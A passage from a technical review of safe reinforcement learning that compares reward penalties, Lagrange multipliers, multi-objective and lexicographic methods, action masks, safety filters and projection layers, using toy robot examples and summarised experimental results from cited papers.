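Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, also add the accumulated cost to the state, but they aim to satisfy limits on average cost as well. Their penalty is λ times the run's total cost if the run exceeds the budget, and zero otherwise. They prove that above some value of λ, the optimal policy under this penalty also meets the limit on average, but they do not prove that it earns as much reward as the best policy within that limit.

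In an example from Jiang and colleagues, two routes each earn 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. If the limit applies to the average cost, the best policy takes the costly routes half of the time and earns 5.5 on average. If it applies to every run, the agent can take only the third route and earns 3. Jiang and colleagues also require the agent to take each route with a probability of at least 0.1. With λ above 1, their agent takes the costly routes as rarely as this rule permits, and earns 4 at an average cost of 3.4 (3.8 in the paper). Without the rule, it would never take them and would earn 3. Raising the penalty therefore still switches the agent from taking the costly routes as often as possible to taking them as rarely as possible.

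The advantage of their method is that a smaller penalty is enough. An ordinary penalty on all costs has to exceed 2.5 per unit in this example, because it also lowers the return from the third route.

An earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), gives a similar threshold for limiting the probability that a run exceeds its budget. A λ of at least the greatest possible gain from ignoring the limit, divided by α times the budget, is enough to keep this probability below α. For the three routes and α = 0.05, the threshold is 5/(0.05 × 4) = 25. This again guarantees safety but not the best return, since at that penalty the agent would avoid the costly routes.

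### Adding the multiplier to the state

To meet a limit on average cost without giving up reward, the agent needs a memory that carries over from one run to the next. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the Lagrange multiplier λ as this memory. During training, the agent learns the best policy for every value of λ. After training, λ keeps changing as the agent acts. It rises when recent costs have been above the limit and falls, though never below zero, when they have been below it.

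Suppose the parcel robot's λ rises by 9.5 after each fall and drops by 0.5 after each run without one. The robot takes the short cut whenever λ is below 24.4. If λ starts just under that value, the robot keeps taking the short cut until it falls. It then uses the corridor for up to 19 runs, until λ is low enough again. Five falls in a hundred runs raise λ by 47.5, and the other 95 runs lower it by the same amount. λ can therefore stay near 24.4 in the long run only if the robot falls in 5% of runs, as its owner intended.

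None of the policies the robot follows along the way solves the constrained problem on its own. In the monitoring task, the agent likewise switched between always leaving a region and always staying there, but over time it spent the required third of its steps in each region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one, and that the average reward comes within a small margin of the best possible. Smaller changes to λ make this margin smaller.

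The guarantee holds only while λ keeps changing. If the designer fixes λ after training, the robot takes either the short cut on every run or the corridor on every run, as with any fixed penalty. The final policy of an algorithm that adjusts the multiplier only during training is therefore not, in general, a solution.

The method uses a penalty at every step, but the designer has to state the limit separately from the reward, and a mechanism outside the reward has to measure costs and adjust the penalty for as long as the robot operates. The limit is therefore an explicit constraint by the definitions used here.

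## Several objectives at once

When an agent has several objectives, its designer can make safety another component of the reward vector, a penalty on every component, or a constraint separate from the vector.

Suppose a delivery robot has two objectives, speed and saving energy, and can follow one of four policies. Each policy gives the same result on every run.

| Policy | Speed | Energy saving | Safe? |
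|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | yes |
| B | 2 | 6 | yes |
| C | 3 | 3 | yes |
| U | 7 | 7 | no |

Policy U takes a short route through a crowded hall and knocks someone over on every run. It dominates the other three policies, so it is the only one on the ordinary Pareto front. If the designer computes that front and then deletes the unsafe policies, nothing is left. The safe Pareto front, computed among A, B and C alone, contains all three, because each beats each of the others on one objective. Li and colleagues say a main difficulty of the subject is that a policy can be the best of the safe ones even though an unsafe policy dominates it.

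### Safety as a third component

Now the designer adds a third component, worth −1 if the robot knocks someone over and 0 otherwise. U becomes (7, 7, −1) and A becomes (6, 2, 0). U stays on the front, and would stay there however large the collision penalty, because no safe policy is as fast. With equal weights, U scores 13, A and B score 8, and C scores 6, so the robot chooses U.

This result depends on the units. If a collision counted as −7 instead of −1, U would score 7 and lose. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, lists this among the field's unsolved problems. The designer has to set a relative scale between the objectives, and a bad choice lets one dominate the rest.

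The larger front is still useful, because deleting its unsafe policies leaves A, B and C. This works in general because any policy that dominates a safe one when safety counts as an objective must be at least as safe, and so is also within the limit. The designer may then have to remove a few policies that are on the front only because they are safer than the limit requires. The drawback is the amount of training, since mapping a front densely means training repeatedly with different weights, as Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LPPG-RL*.

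### A penalty on both components

Suppose instead the penalty lowers both of U's values by p, to (7 − p, 7 − p). Penalising only one value would not be enough, since a user who cared only about the other would still get U.

If speed has weight w and energy has weight 1 − w, U scores 7 − p for every w, A scores 2 + 4w and B scores 6 − 4w. A and B both score 4 at w = 1/2, and at any other w one of them scores more than 4. When p exceeds 3, U scores less than 4, so no choice of w makes the weighted sum select it.

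Dominating U requires a larger penalty. A and B dominate U only when p is at least 5, because each has a value of 2 on one objective. C has a value of 3 on both objectives, so it dominates U when p is greater than 4.

| Penalty | Value of U | Policies on the front | Best with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (5, 5) | A, B, U | U |
| 3.5 | (3.5, 3.5) | A, B, U | A or B |
| 4.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | A, B, C | A or B |

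With a penalty of 3.5, U is on the front and keeps C off it, although no weights select U. For any weights, at least one of A and B scores higher than U, but which one may depend on the weights. The better of the two always scores at least as much as their average, which is what a policy worth (4, 4) would score, and U scores less than that under any weights. U is still on the front because dominance compares it with one actual policy at a time, and none of the four policies is worth (4, 4).

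Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe the same situation for a self-driving car that trades speed against comfort. One of the car's policies is on the Pareto front, but no weighting of the two objectives makes it the best. The same is true of C when U is excluded.

A penalty just above 3 is enough if the final choice always maximises a weighted sum, but not if a user picks from a list of the policies on the front or if the scalarisation is not a weighted sum. For example, a user may want to maximise the worse of the two objectives. With a penalty of 3.5, U scores 3.5 by this rule, C scores 3, and A and B score 2, so the rule selects U.

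The gap closes if the robot may toss a coin before each run to decide between A and B. The coin toss is worth (4, 4) on average, so it dominates U once p exceeds 3. In general, if U has value uᵢ on objective i, some safe policy with values vᵢ dominates it once

p > min over safe policies of max over i of (uᵢ − vᵢ).

The largest difference is 5 for A and B, 4 for C and 3 for the coin toss. When the agent may mix safe policies freely, this threshold equals the one for weighted sums. This follows from the same kind of duality that links a limit on cost to its multiplier.

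However, the coin toss helps only a user who cares about averages over many runs. Deschamps and colleagues distinguish scalarising the average result from scalarising each run and then averaging. The coin toss averages (4, 4), where the worse objective is 4, but each run selects either A or B, where the worse objective is 2. A user who applies the rule to each run would still prefer U until the penalty exceeds 4.

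These thresholds are all reductions in U's value, so the penalty itself has to be larger if the collision comes late in the run or is only probable, as with a single reward. The penalty also has to suit the units of each component. If the energy values were 200, 600, 300 and 700 instead of 2, 6, 3 and 7, a penalty of 4.5 would barely change them.

A separate constraint avoids these calculations by excluding U before the comparison starts. The user can then choose among A, B and C by any rule. However, an agent within the limit gains nothing by being even safer. Smith and colleagues prefer a flexible trade-off that penalises large losses very steeply. In a toy problem with breakable bottles, their agent found a solution faster than one that first met a safety threshold and only then pursued its task. A designer can combine the two approaches, using a limit to exclude unacceptable policies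 and a safety component to reward extra caution among the rest.

### Learning the safe front

Li and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and runs of fixed length. At the start, the agent does not know the rewards, the costs or the effects of its actions. Their algorithm has to find a policy on the safe front while every policy it tries stays within the limits.

To choose a point on the front, they use a smoothed version of the rule about the worst objective. Let Vᵢ\* be the best value that any safe policy reaches on objective i, and let λᵢ be the user's weight on that objective. The agent minimises

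μ log Σ exp(λᵢ(Vᵢ\* + ι − Vᵢ)/μ),

where μ sets the amount of smoothing and ι is a small constant. When μ is small, this is close to minimising the largest weighted shortfall. The best safe values in the example are 6 and 6, so C falls short by 3 on both objectives, while A and B each fall short by 4 on one. With equal weights and a small μ, the rule selects C from the three, which no weighted sum does. If the agent may randomise, it selects the coin toss instead, with shortfalls of 2 and 2. Li and colleagues prove that, with randomised policies allowed, varying the weights in this rule reaches every point of the safe front and no others.

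The agent does not know the values Vᵢ\*, so it learns them by running an extra policy for each objective alongside its main policy. These extra policies have to be safe too.

The algorithm keeps its candidate policies safe using a policy that the designer already knows to be strictly within the limits. For each new candidate, it calculates the highest expected cost consistent with the data so far. If that cost is above the limit, it mixes the two policies by choosing one at random before each run. For example, if the limit is 5, the known policy costs 2 and the candidate may cost up to 8, the agent chooses the known policy with probability (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5, so the expected cost is at most 5.

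With high probability, this keeps the expected cost of every policy the agent executes within the limits, from the first run to the last. In the example, half of the runs follow a candidate that may cost 8 on average, and single runs may cost more.

Having a known policy is also a substantial requirement. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits. The known policy's expected cost must be strictly below the limit, and costs are never negative, so no such policy exists when the limit is zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a robot that must never knock anyone over, which is the kind of case where penalties work best. A narrow margin below the limit also slows learning. The main term in the bound on the agent's error grows with the inverse square of the margin and shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving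 the margin can require sixteen times as many runs for the same bound.

If the designer knows the safe policy but not its costs, the agent can run that policy first to measure them, and the guarantee still holds. If the designer knows neither, the agent has to search for a safe policy and may exceed the limits while searching. Li and colleagues prove that the total excess stays below a constant, however long training continues.

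### Constraints for neural networks

Algorithms that train a neural network policy usually adjust its parameters in small steps along a gradient, the direction that raises an objective fastest. With several objectives, the gradients can conflict, and a step that increases speed may also increase energy use. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that chooses steps to reduce these conflicts, but only while the policy approximately satisfies every constraint. If the policy violates a constraint, the method ignores the objectives and takes a step to reduce that violation.

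*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) treats the objectives themselves as constraints. At each step, its algorithm, CoMOGA, searches for the smallest change to the policy that improves every objective by an amount proportional to the user's weight on it and keeps every estimated cost within its limit. If the policy is already over a limit, the algorithm ignores the objectives and only tries to reduce the costs.

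CoMOGA was tested on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots that had to follow speed commands and save energy, with constraints on balance, body height and foot timing. In further tests, robots had to reach goals without hitting obstacles. CoMOGA met the constraints in every task, and its Pareto fronts scored highest on the usual measure of coverage. Two of the comparison methods violated a constraint in at least one obstacle task.

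One of those two, LP3, treats each constraint as another objective and adjusts its weight during training to keep the cost below a threshold. Kim and colleagues note that this amounts to the Lagrangian method. The constraint is therefore explicit, even though safety is a component of the reward vector. When they replaced CoMOGA's own handling of constraints with Lagrange multipliers, training on the legged robots became unstable.

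Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policies may cover only a narrow part of the safe front, because no objective is allowed to get worse. A robot that had reached C, with values (3, 3), could not move to A, because its energy value would have to fall from 3 to 2.

### Safety first at any price

A lexicographic agent maximises its objectives in strict order. If safety comes first, it gives up any amount of speed for even the smallest gain in safety. Among the four policies, A, B and C tie on safety, so an agent that ranks speed second chooses A, the fastest of the three.

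This differs from a constraint, which stops favouring safety once the limit is met. The robot described earlier has two routes through traffic, one earning 10 with a collision risk of 0.0010 and the other earning 1 with a risk of 0.0009. Under a limit of 0.0010, the constrained robot takes the route that earns 10, while a lexicographic robot takes the safer one. Under a limit of 0.0005, the constrained problem has no solution, but the lexicographic robot still takes the safer route. Skalse and colleagues consider this the main advantage of their approach, because the designer does not need to know in advance how much safety the environment allows.

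Such a ranking violates the axiom of continuity, because no chance of a faster delivery makes up for even the smallest loss of safety. In general, therefore, no single number can represent it. For the two routes, though, any penalty above 90,000 leads to the same choice.

One of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms learns separate action values for each objective. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose safety value is within a small tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the highest value on the next objective. The tolerance is necessary because the estimated safety values of equally safe actions are never exactly equal. The proof that the agent finds the right policy requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which the designer usually cannot know. With a larger tolerance t, the final policy can lose up to t/(1 − γ) in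 safety, which is 100t when γ = 0.99.

Another of their algorithms trains a policy network to reach the best level of safety it can. It then uses a Lagrange multiplier to hold safety at that level while it improves the next objective, so the agent finds the limit of the safety constraint itself.

Neither algorithm prevents unsafe actions during training, and the proof for the first requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly. The trained agents had mixed results. On a grid with unsafe squares and random slips, the safest agent earned no reward, though two other lexicographic agents earned more than the constrained methods at a similar level of safety. In a simulated road junction with heavy traffic, all the trained agents caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but they still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing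 gracefully. This behaviour is of doubtful value when safety is the first objective, because the agent keeps pursuing its task after failing to be safe. With a stated limit, the designer would at least see that the agent had not met it.

Qiu and colleagues object that earlier lexicographic methods need thresholds tuned to the scale of the rewards. Their algorithm starts from the gradient of the lowest-ranked objective and finds the nearest direction that does not make any higher-ranked objective worse. A direction that leaves safety unchanged cannot make an unsafe policy safe, so in some updates the algorithm leaves out the lower-ranked objectives and works only on the higher ones.

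They tested it on a map where the agent had to stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

| Algorithm | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| LPA (earlier method) | −19, failed | 714 |
| LPPO (Skalse and colleagues) | −20, failed | 740 |
| New method, all objectives in every update | −12, failed | 704 |
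| New method in full | 0, succeeded | 427 |

The three agents that failed on safety all scored higher on the goal, so a designer who looked only at the goal would have preferred them.

### Weights that make a norm win

Researchers in machine ethics have worked on the related problem of choosing weights so that an agent always puts a moral norm before its task. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many papers add ethics as another reward, while in others ethical behaviour earns no reward and unethical behaviour may be penalised.

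Manel Rodriguez-Soto and coauthors developed ethical embedding, in which the agent has an individual objective and an ethical one. The ethical objective combines a penalty for breaking norms with a reward for praiseworthy acts. The designer looks for weights under which every optimal policy also does as well as possible on the ethical objective. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that the weights should also interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible, so the designer should not simply choose an arbitrarily large number.

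*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states the basic result for an agent with one task and one ethical objective. If at least one ethical policy exists, there is a finite weight w such that every policy that maximises

V_task + w · V_ethical

is optimal on the ethical objective.

In the delivery robot example, the ethical weight w needed to rule out U depends on how the user weights speed and energy. Let those two weights add up to one, and let the ethical component be −1 for U and 0 for every other policy. If the user cares only about speed, U is ahead of the best safe policy by 7 − 6 = 1, so w must be above 1. If the user weights speed and energy equally, U is ahead by 3, so w must be above 3. A weight above 3 works for every user. It has the same effect on the scores as a penalty above 3 on both components, so it has the same limits.

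Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2023) extend the guarantee to several learning agents by designing environments in which all of them put a shared ethical objective before their own. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several values, handled in a fixed order. In the paper's demonstration, the values are safety, achievement (the agent's own task) and comfort, and the agent's behaviour changes with their order. Someone still has to choose that order and decide what counts as a violation. The systematic review argues that researchers should now treat the use of multiple objectives and constraints as established, and concentrate on how to represent ethics in them.

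### What several rewards can express

Sometimes no single reward makes all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks whether a vector of rewards can do better. The designer supplies finite lists of good and bad policies. The reward vector expresses the task if every good policy reaches a minimum value on every component and every bad policy falls below the minimum on at least one.

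Suppose the robot that has to cross exactly one of two wet patches at full speed earns (1, −1) for each fast crossing and (0, 0) for each slow one, and the minimum values are 1 and −1. One fast and one slow crossing give (1, −1), which meets both minimums. Two slow crossings give (0, 0), which is too low on the first component, and two fast ones give (2, −2), which is too low on the second. Miura's example has the same structure.

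Miura's general result depends on how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Miura proves that suitable rewards and minimums exist if and only if no bad policy has the same frequencies as a mixture of the good ones. The reward vector never needs more components than there are bad policies. If all the policies are deterministic, suitable rewards exist as long as no good policy has the same frequencies as a bad one.

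A single reward with a minimum value is enough only if no mixture of good policies matches any mixture of bad ones. The wet patches don't meet this condition, because choosing at random between the two good policies makes the robot cross each patch fast half the time, and so does choosing at random between the two bad ones.

Randomised policies also show a limit of vectors. Suppose the robot tosses a separate coin at each patch. It then crosses both patches fast in a quarter of its runs, which is unacceptable, but it has the same frequencies as an even mixture of the two good policies, so any minimums that admit the good policies also admit this one. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) makes a similar point about testing agents, which is that a plot of average return against average violations cannot show whether an agent meets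 its objective on each run or only on average.

In Miura's theorem, the agent has to meet minimum values, which act like the limits in a constrained problem, and does not maximise anything. The theorem therefore does not support putting safety into the reward vector and choosing weights, though it can be misread that way. Miura leaves the corresponding question about Pareto fronts to future work.

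### When users change the weights

One reason to keep objectives separate is that users can then change their priorities. Kim and colleagues train a network that takes the user's weights as an input, so it can change its behaviour without further training. One version of Li and colleagues' algorithm explores once, without knowing any weights, and then computes a safe policy for whatever weights a user supplies. Deschamps and colleagues give two examples of changing priorities: a car owner who has an emergency and a driverless taxi that adapts to each passenger. They also warn that a user's preferences can conflict with the norms the agent should follow.

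If safety is one of the weighted components, such a conflict can arise by accident. Suppose the delivery robot starts with weights of 0.1 on speed, 0.1 on energy and 0.8 on safety. U scores 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, and A and B score 0.8, so the robot is safe. A user who only wants a faster delivery then raises the weight on speed to 0.4. Because the weights must add up to one, the weight on safety falls to 0.5. U now scores 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0 and A scores 2.6, so the robot drives through the crowded hall.

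The designer can prevent this by not letting the user change the safety weight, or by penalising every component. With a penalty of 4.5 on both speed and energy, U is not the best policy under any weighting of those two objectives. But the penalty may be too small if the owner adds an objective. Suppose the owner also wants the robot to be quiet, and U scores 12 on quietness while every safe policy scores 2. With the same penalty on all three components, U still scores 7.5 on quietness, so a user who cares mainly about noise gets U. The penalty would have to exceed 10 to rule out U for every user.

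A separate constraint excludes U whatever the new objective, so the user's weights only decide which safe policy the robot follows. For a trained network, this holds only if the network has learned to stay within the limits at every setting of the weights, including those that were rare in training.

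## Forbidding actions outright

A network that has learned to stay within a limit may still exceed it in situations that were rare in training. A designer who can't accept this risk can put a mechanism between the agent and its environment that stops forbidden actions from taking effect, whatever the agent has learned. The mechanism has to detect a forbidden action before the agent carries it out, so the designer needs to know something about the environment in advance.

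### Masks, shields, filters and projection

An action mask is a list of the actions that the agent may take in each state. The designer gave the parcel robot a mask by removing the short cut from its list of actions in the store room. To write a mask, the designer must know which actions are acceptable in every state. This is easy for legal moves in a board game but harder for steering a car.

An action is often unsafe only because of where it leads. Suppose the robot is 5 metres from the edge of the stairwell and driving straight towards it at a speed of 2. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and it then moves forward by its new speed in metres. It needs 1 metre to stop from a speed of 2, and 3 metres to stop from a speed of 3. If it speeds up, it will be 2 metres from the edge at a speed of 3 and will fall. If it keeps its speed, it will be 3 metres from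 the edge and can still stop. A safety filter checks this at every step. Here it lets the robot brake or keep its speed, and replaces speeding up with one of those actions, so the robot never leaves the viability kernel.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe three kinds of filter, which need different knowledge:

- A predictive filter simulates what would follow the proposed action, so it needs a model of how the system moves.
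- A filter based on a control barrier function slows the agent as it approaches the boundary of a safe set, so it needs a formula for such a set.
- A reachability filter keeps the agent inside the largest possible safe set, which the designer has to compute beforehand.

A shield does similar work, but the designer derives it from a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states.

With projection, the filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, so if the speed limit is 2 and the agent proposes 5, the robot drives at 2. The designer has to supply the boundary of the permitted actions in every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that these actions form a convex set, one without dents or holes, so there is only one nearest action.

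None of these mechanisms needs to know the task reward or how bad a failure would be.

### A mask as an infinite penalty

Many agents choose actions with a neural network that gives each action a score and then a probability proportional to e raised to that score. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give an example with four actions that each have a score of 1, and so a probability of one quarter. To mask one of them, the program replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. The other three actions then have a probability of one third each, and the computer rounds the masked action's probability to zero. The usual learning step does not update the masked score, and Huang and Ontañón prove that this step remains correct for the masked policy.

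The large negative score resembles a penalty, and *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for "verbalized action masking", expresses the relationship in terms of rewards. The state in its decision problem includes the mask, which lists the allowed actions. An allowed action earns its usual reward, while any other action earns −P and ends the run. If P is finite, the mask is a soft constraint, because the agent can still weigh a banned action's value against the values of other actions. As P tends to infinity, the optimal policy gives banned actions a probability of zero, as a hard mask does.

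A finite penalty is enough for an agent that maximises its return exactly. Taking a banned action ends the run with a return of −P. If the agent can always earn at least V by taking only allowed actions, any P greater than −V makes the optimal policies the same as under the mask. An agent with an entropy bonus gives every action some probability at any finite penalty, so it rules out banned actions only in the limit of an infinite penalty.

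The penalty in this argument is for taking a banned action, not for a bad outcome. An infinite penalty for collisions would rule out every route with any chance of one. A mask that bans the loading bay removes only the route through it and does not change the risks on other routes.

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to a language model that plays chess. The prompt lists the allowed moves, and a program checks the answer. The model can still name a move that is not on the list, but it then receives a finite penalty, so the constraint is implicit by the definitions used here, even though the prompt states the rule. The constraint is meant to aid exploration rather than safety. After the model has tried some moves without finding the best one, the program removes them from the list and prompts the model again. This made learning more efficient and improved the model's play.

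### Masks and penalties in training

Even when a mask and a penalty have the same optimal policies, the agent may find an optimal policy more easily with one than the other. Huang and Ontañón tested this in 2020 with a simple strategy game, in which an agent earned a reward of 1 each time a worker harvested a resource or brought one back to base. For each command, the agent had to pick a square on the map, but usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so a random pick was valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 290 on the largest.

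Some agents had a mask on the choice of units. Others received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table gives average returns over four training runs.

| Map | Best return with any penalty | Return with mask | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

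On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask, but a penalty of 1 led to a return of zero. On the larger maps, no penalty worked. With a penalty of 1, the agents on the three smaller maps made no invalid choices of unit by the end of training, but they earned almost no reward because they had not learned to do the task. The masked agents took only moderately longer on larger maps, needing 9% of the training time to solve the smallest and 18% to solve the largest.

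The game discarded these actions, so they were useless but not dangerous. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to find a few good actions among hundreds of penalised ones. The task would be easier for an agent with only a few unsafe actions to avoid.

When the researchers removed the mask after training, the agents on the two largest maps picked a square without a valid unit 150 to 165 times per run, in runs of at most 200 steps. They had never needed to learn which squares held a valid unit. An agent trained under a penalty has to learn this, and it keeps that knowledge after training.

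### Filtering without losing return

Researchers have often assumed that a filter limits how well an agent can learn its task. Oh and colleagues prove that a good enough filter does not. They work with a version of the viability kernel, written Ω\*, from which the agent can avoid failure whatever chance does. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω\*. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions in every state s of Ω\*:

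- whatever action a the agent proposes, the executed action φ(s, a) is safe;
- if a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

The second condition means that the filter never interferes without need. The agent trains with an ordinary algorithm, as if the filter were part of its environment. Oh and colleagues assume that every run starts inside Ω\*, that rewards are bounded and that the environment does not change over time. They then prove three results:

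1. The agent never fails during training, whatever actions it proposes.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter, provided that it still explores enough.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter comes within ε of the best return of any safe policy.

The third result follows from the two conditions. The filter passes every safe action and turns every other action into a safe one, so the actions that come out of it are exactly the safe ones. Therefore

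max over all actions a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe actions a of Q(s, a).

The filtered problem and the constrained problem then have the same equation for their optimal values, and that equation has only one solution.

When outcomes are certain, a large enough penalty also leads to the best safe policy. But the filter prevents failures during training, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty. The same filter works for any number of tasks, as long as the environment and the failure set stay the same.

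### Finding such a filter

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists. Such a filter is easy to define if Ω\* contains at least one state, because it can replace each unsafe action with any safe one. But Ω\* may be empty. For example, if a gust of wind can push a drone any distance, with longer pushes less and less likely, then every action carries some risk of a crash and no state belongs to Ω\*. The extended version of the paper, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), proves that from any state outside Ω\*, every fixed policy has some chance of failure.

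Ω\* can also be too small to be useful. If all the parcel robot's routes cross traffic but it can wait safely in the store room, a perfect filter keeps it there forever. By the theorem, this is the best safe policy, but the robot delivers nothing. A designer who wants deliveries has to accept some risk and set a penalty or a risk budget.

Even when Ω\* is large, the designer still has to compute it. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. In their two test tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the agent observes 40 and 72 quantities, so they trained neural networks to estimate which states are safe and to control a simulated car in an emergency. They built two filters from these networks. The value-based filter relies on the safety estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed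 by up to 100 steps of emergency control, and allows the action only if the car would come safely to a stop.

In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a wall. The researchers compared the filters with two baselines, training each method five times. The first baseline was CPO, with a limit on expected cost. The second was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, with episodes that ended at the first violation. Because rewards were positive, ending an episode early meant losing further reward, which acted as an implicit constraint.

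With the rollout-based filter, the agent had no violations in either task. With the value-based filter, it had some, but fewer than either baseline. On the goal task, both filtered agents earned about as much as SAC, while CPO needed much longer training to catch up. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the most. Oh and colleagues suggest that fast driving often leads to the wall, so the filter spared the agent many unproductive runs. The number of SAC's violations levelled off during training, which fits the case for implicit constraints, but the agent learned to avoid failure only after failing many times.

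The violation counts cover only the training on the tasks, which took 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. They exclude the earlier two million steps of training for the emergency policy. The rollout-based filter also needs a simulator whenever the car is driving. It is not perfect in the theorem's sense, because it blocks any action from which this emergency policy cannot recover, even if a better one could. The researchers chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several values and looking at returns and violations, much as a designer tunes a penalty.

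### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) starts from a small safe set instead of computing the largest one. The designer first finds a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe forever, such as the states close to a steady hover. The agent then learns a backup policy that brings the system into this region quickly and without a violation. A state counts as safe if the backup succeeds in a simulation within a set time, so the designer doesn't have to prove anything about the backup policy itself. Finally, the agent learns its task with a projection layer, which changes each proposed action as little as possible while ensuring that the backup would still succeed.

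The researchers tested the method on two tasks that reward unsafe behaviour. In the first, a vehicle is rewarded for following a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. In the second, a quadrotor is rewarded for following a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above the ceiling. Two of the baselines used only a penalty of 1 or 1,000 for each step outside the limits. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested it in 10,000 runs. They report tracking errors instead of returns, but the task reward falls as these errors grow.

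| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error (m) | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
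| Projection, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
| Projection, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

The penalty of 1 was far too small to keep the vehicle in its lane. Where the path is furthest from the centre, a vehicle at the edge of its lane is 0.7 metres off the path. The reward function subtracts 50 × (0.7/1.8)², or about 7.6 per step, for that error, so the vehicle loses less reward by leaving the lane and taking the penalty of 1.

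With the penalty of 1,000, the quadrotor almost always stayed below the ceiling, and its worst violation was 4 millimetres. The vehicle stayed in its lane in every test run but followed its path poorly. With the learned backup, the vehicle was also safe in every run, and it had smaller errors in position, speed and direction. A safe run incurs no penalty, so this policy would also have scored higher under the penalty of 1,000. The penalised agent had therefore failed to find a better policy, which is a problem with learning and not with the optimal policy.

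The large penalty still compares well with some of the explicit methods. On the quadrotor task it led to a smaller position error than the barrier-function filter, predictive shielding or projection with a hand-designed backup, though it also led to a tiny number of violations. But the hand-designed backup led to smaller errors in speed and orientation, and predictive shielding to a smaller error in orientation. Yun and colleagues tried only two penalties, so one between 1 and 1,000 might have worked better.

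The explicit methods with poor tracking were over-cautious and blocked safe actions that they could not identify as safe. The hand-designed backup could rescue the quadrotor from 60% of the sampled states, and the learned one from 84%. Near the ceiling, where the task is hardest, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. The barrier-function filter did worse because it could adjust only the quadrotor's thrust, not its rotation. Yun and colleagues prove that if the second training phase is solved ideally, the agent gets the best return of any policy that the backup can certify. This equals the best safe return only if the backup can certify one of the best safe policies.

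Giving the backup more time can reduce this caution. In a separate test, the vehicle's backup had three seconds instead of one to reach the safe region. At a speed of 5 metres per second, the resulting safe set covered 98% of the largest possible one.

Like the mask, the projection layer has to stay in place after training. When the researchers switched it off, the quadrotor went through the ceiling in all 1,000 test runs, by about half a metre on average. When they added the layer to an agent that had trained without it, every run was safe, but training with the layer reduced the position error by a further 45%.

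### Many proposals, one executed action

Projection can also hide useful information from the agent. Suppose the permitted speeds run from 0 to 2 and the best speed is 1.5. If the robot proposes 3, 5 or 8, it drives at 2 each time and earns the same reward. An agent that proposes 8 therefore can't tell from the reward that it should propose a lower speed. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing and study how it depends on where the designer places the filter.

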